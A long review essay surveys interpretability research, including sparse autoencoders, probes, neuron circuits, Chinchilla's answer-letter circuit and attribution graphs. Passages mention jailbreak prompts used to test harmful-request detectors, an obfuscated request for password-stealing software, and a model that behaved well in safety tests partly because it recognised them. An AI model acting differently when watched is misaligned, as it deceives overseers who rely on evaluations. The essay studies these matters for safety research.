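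Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if features there respond to meaning, but stayed low in random networks. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. So SAEs do find something in trained networks that isn't there in random ones, but the average score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues agree, and don't claim that SAEs trained on real models find only artefacts. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

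### The dead salmon and a statistical remedy

Several interpretability methods, including SAEs and circuit searches, produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is the same kind of problem neuroscientists demonstrated in 2009, when they showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. When researchers test thousands of regions, some will pass by chance unless they correct for the number of tests.

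The paper's first remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks as well. The researcher picks a score for how good an explanation is, computes it for the real network, and repeats the procedure on B networks with the same design and random weights. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

is an upper limit on how often a network with nothing to explain would do this well. With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

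The paper tries this on linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a model's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already available from the words themselves, so a probe can find it even if the network has computed nothing.

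The paper calls this test a low bar, because passing it shows only that training made a difference. The result also depends on which score researchers use. Many of Heap and colleagues' trained networks would probably fail to beat the random ones on the average description score, but they might pass easily on the spread over tokens. Other comparisons answer different questions; randomising a single block, for example, can show whether an effect depends on what that block learned. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain their explanations are and, where several fit equally well, report all of them.

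### Detectors on unfamiliar prompts

If SAE features were the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should keep working on new kinds of text, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses the entire activity vector and could easily rely on incidental patterns in its training data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by training detectors of harmful requests on the activity of Gemma 2 9B. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and with harmless requests that looked harmful.

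The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features they fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

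SAEs do badly at this task partly because they lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed the loss. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do badly.

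Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much wider comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from a front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results if a researcher chose the method for each task without looking at the test data. With plenty of training data, adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. Adding them also gave no meaningful gain when data were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. For data with many wrong labels, they compared an SAE probe directly with a linear probe and again found no advantage on average.

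An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they tried this too, SAE probes did win more often, until the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt:

| SAE probes use | Ordinary probes use | Share of tasks SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
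| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| whole prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| either | either | 8.7% |

The post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

On eight tasks where the test text was of a different kind from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64 and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so the description was accurate for the English text but not in general.

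### Are SAEs better for discovery?

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can label examples of it, so an ordinary probe is enough. SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model or a pattern in medical records that predicts illness.

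Both groups with negative results found unintended patterns in datasets by using SAE features. While building their detector, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing the SAE with a linear probe. This helped the probe too, so the final scores understate how useful the SAE had been. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation feature to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human-written ones.

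They could also have found this without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary probe on a large body of other text, it too responded most to punctuation. The advantage may therefore be mostly one of convenience, though Smith and colleagues are not sure that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. (Their overall results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, which the next section discusses.)

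The defence is reasonable, partly because an SAE can meet a lower standard when it is used for discovery. A feature that appears with only one seed can still point to a real problem in the data, provided that someone then checks it by other means. But the defence gives up the larger claim that the features are the model's own units, and any explanation built from them depends on that claim.

### Back to neurons

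Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. Two works from 2026 question this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, shows that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons represented the MLP block by the coordinates of its output, each of which mixes contributions from all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits of similar quality were about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits by replacing the usual attribution method with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten.

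In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the separate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

Neurons also avoid two of the problems above, because they involve no reconstruction error and don't depend on the seed of a second network. But the neurons in a small circuit may not each have a single meaning. The agreement circuits also came from four sentence templates, and each circuit was tested on 40 sentence pairs from the same template, so the scores are little evidence about agreement in other kinds of sentence. Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt is a further reason for caution.

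In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata makes the much stronger claim, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons were understandable all along and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the ones that seemed not to be. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced circuits.

Part of Cammarata's case is that he and his colleagues misread their own example. *Zoom In* described a car feature that spread into several unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier in whose last layer the early work had found almost no interpretable neurons. With an improved design but the same size and training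 data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

For language models, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately), about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, though it used an older model and weaker tools. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded from it. One neuron, for example, first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself",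 which doesn't contain that sequence.

The retrained classifier is the most persuasive evidence, because it shows that much of the confusion in a well-known case came from the network's design. How clean a network's neurons are can therefore depend on its design, so a result for one network needn't hold for another. The 90% figure is less solid, because Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weak activity one includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

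In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) accepts that the work is careful but asks which texts it used. A companion post from Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one kind of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and that automatic descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Both results could hold on ordinary text and fail elsewhere, just as the living-room feature would have passed any audit that used only English. The critic would like the same tests run on random strings of words, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, since interpretability is supposed to help most where a model behaves unexpectedly.

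## Large models: how much of their behaviour circuits have explained

Most circuits described so far come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. But some abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers have to search large models directly to explain them. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Two years later Anthropic applied a different method to one of its commercial models.

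### How Chinchilla picks a letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions. The model has to know the right answer and find the letter in front of it. Smaller versions of Chinchilla seem unable to find the letter. The seven-billion-parameter version got 26% of questions right when it had to give a letter, which is no better than guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The largest version got 68% with letters and 65% with text. The researchers studied only how the model finds the letter, using six topics on which it does especially well.

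Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. The researchers calculated how much each one directly adds to the logit of the correct letter, compared with the other three. 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, under 1% of the components, supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activity of these 45 components on one question with their activity on a second question that had a different answer, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the second question.

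In the part of the circuit that Lieberum and colleagues understood best, a few heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer. Later heads, which the researchers call correct-letter heads, use this information to attend to the matching label and copy it to the output. Some other heads always attend to the same letter, and most of the MLP blocks help with only one or two letters. The researchers couldn't explain why, when the right answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own made the model *less* likely to choose B.

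Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what information the correct-letter heads use. An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each earlier position, and attends to the positions whose keys match the query. For the labels A to D, they could reduce the varying part of these vectors to three dimensions without hurting performance. The keys for the four labels lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item". If so, the same three dimensions should work with other labels.

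Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the prompt's introduction made no significant difference. But the three dimensions recovered only a third to half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P. The researchers conclude that the heads use both a general signal for list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. The heads seemed to contribute nothing when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, though this is harder to interpret because Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions.

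The circuit carried over to an artificial task in which the model only had to find the option that matched a given word, with largely the same components responsible. So the list of components generalised better than the description of what they compute, much as it did for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit.

### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's method describes a computation in terms of features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues used it to trace the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can replace the block. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.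 At layer 3, for example:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ is the activity of the layer's features, and ŷ₃ is the predicted output of the MLP block. E and D are the transcoder's learned weights. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training works much as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On average, about 235 features were active per token.

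Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Errors in one layer affect the next, so the replacement can drift from the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones.

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement in two ways. They add an error term to each predicted output, equal to the real output minus the prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the real model's values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error terms supply whatever the features missed.

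Once attention is fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 (these numbers are invented). The attribution graph shows every such contribution as an arrow. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the error terms. Arrows lead out of the error terms but never into them, so the graph can't show what produces the errors.

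The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning step keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Ameisen and colleagues score the pruned graph for completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. Smaller graphs are easier to read but explain less. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

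Finally, the researchers group related features by hand and test the resulting account on the real model. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step.

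### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because of a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified B as the right option, because that step depends on where the attention heads attend. Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained this step in Chinchilla by studying heads.

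Error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. In one case, the user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. They think there were so many error terms because the transcoder predicts typical text better than unusual text like this prompt. That is a serious limitation for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

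A graph also describes only one prompt. To see how far features generalise, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, although one might expect a general "say *during*" feature to be. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. If a mechanism uses different features on different prompts, comparing the graphs for two prompts may not reveal that the mechanism is the same.

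The researchers' descriptions of the features can be wrong too. For addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the descriptions they had based only on examples of text. For instance, they had described a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where no complete list of inputs exists.

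### Later work on these problems

The clearest progress has been on attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined how pairs of features determine where Haiku's heads attend. They used 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user intended harm reduced accuracy to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm combined with features for refusal to reduce attention to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but it covers a whole set of questions and explains something the original graphs left out. It addresses how a harmful purpose changes the answer, which is a narrower question than how the model finds the right letter.

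Others are trying to replace the attention heads themselves with interpretable parts. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trains separate transcoders to reproduce where GPT-2's heads attend and what they copy.

A description that holds for every prompt would have to come from the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret these weights for small sums but found most of them hard to understand. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one likely reason. Features have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which someone reading the weights would mistake for a real connection. Many of the weights in Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. To find out which weights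 matter, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much each weight affects the output and whether it helps, which is a long way from doing the same for a commercial model.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make graphs for models with public weights, because the company released its software with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

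### From a successful graph to an understood model

Anthropic's researchers chose the prompts themselves, judged informally whether a graph was satisfying, and explained only part of the computation even in the good cases, so the figure of one quarter doesn't measure how much of Haiku's behaviour they explained. A mechanism they found on one prompt may also be absent from similar ones. In one well-known example, features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active in Haiku before it began the line of verse ending in that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan the others or the transcoder lacked the right features. A random sample of prompts, with a fixed standard for success, would better show how much the method explains.

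A graph can also describe a mechanism convincingly without making a falsifiable prediction. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the real model, but some of these tests were lenient. They usually changed several features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and made the change at whichever layer gave the largest effect. Their method also guarantees that the effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. The effect on the model's answer is a better test, because the method did not guarantee that Haiku would say "Sacramento". More systematic tests gave mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly features affect one another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects, but after a change to the activity, the corrected replacement and the real model diverged more with each layer.

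The random-letter test in Chinchilla, for example, checked a riskier prediction of the list-position account, that the labels wouldn't matter. This turned out to be only partly true. Lieberum and colleagues learned more about the limits of their explanation from this result than from any of the tests with A, B, C and D.

Even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to its successor. A transcoder is specific to the model it was trained on, so each new model needs another one, which is expensive to train. The studies of Haiku, a 2024 model, don't directly explain the models that Anthropic released in 2026. Universality, the idea that different models learn similar circuits, would help, but the Chinchilla results show one way it could fail. The large model could find the letter of the right answer but the smaller one from the same family couldn't, so the smaller model had no corresponding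 circuit to find.

### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability as a whole rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns without tracing every molecule or neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model should be able to do it too. A short explanation will therefore leave things out, probably including the unusual cases in which a model is most likely to be dangerous.

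GPT-2's indirect-object circuit scored well on average but failed to reproduce most of the model's rare errors, which fits the point about unusual cases. A model's size is a strong argument against a short explanation of the whole model, but a much weaker one against an explanation of a single behaviour. One can describe how a model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer without listing all the information it stores about the exam topics.

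Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field has produced almost no useful results in more than a decade of work. They cite the months of work on analysing Chinchilla and say that the components identified there did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is somewhat unfair, because the components did worse only when the labels changed, and changes in punctuation and wording made no significant difference. Hendrycks and Hiscott would move resources to representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjusts those patterns directly. They don't want all circuit research to end, but they think safety plans should assume it will fail.

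Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a milder conclusion in December 2025, when it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Several of its members had helped to find the circuits for modular addition and permutations, and those in Chinchilla. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Sparse dictionaries of features still had large errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. The team was also now interested in behaviour that involved long written reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

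The team proposes that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and measure progress on a "proxy task", a concrete test that stands in for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate for a given number of active features, but learned little from this about what SAEs were good for. It learned far more by testing them as detectors of harmful requests, and the poor results were one reason it gave SAE research a lower priority.

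The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a circuit and with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. As with circuits, though, a direction found with one pair of prompts may not work in other situations or in the next model. The DeepMind team acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only models that openly write that they are going to lie.

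*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* keeps ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, to be judged by whether it helps with real tasks. One risk is that basic research may take longer to become useful than the ten years the team has in mind, while a simple method can do best on today's tasks without deepening understanding. The risk is smaller if the tasks include testing predictions that follow from an explanation, as the team recommends. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively should be able to find a small change to the prompt that makes it stop.

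Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had mainly worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. By December 2026 the team was focusing on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less.

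The team also continues to do basic research, but some of its newer methods don't trace circuits. The Jacobian lens, for instance, reads out which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. A list of these concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next.

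Turner and colleagues still describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, and their one-layer model is an attempt to remove one of the obstacles. Cammarata hypothesises that most neurons are already understandable. If he is right, researchers could trace circuits through a large model's own neurons without training a transcoder for each new model. They would still have to explain the large model's attention patterns and find out whether the circuits work on more than one prompt.
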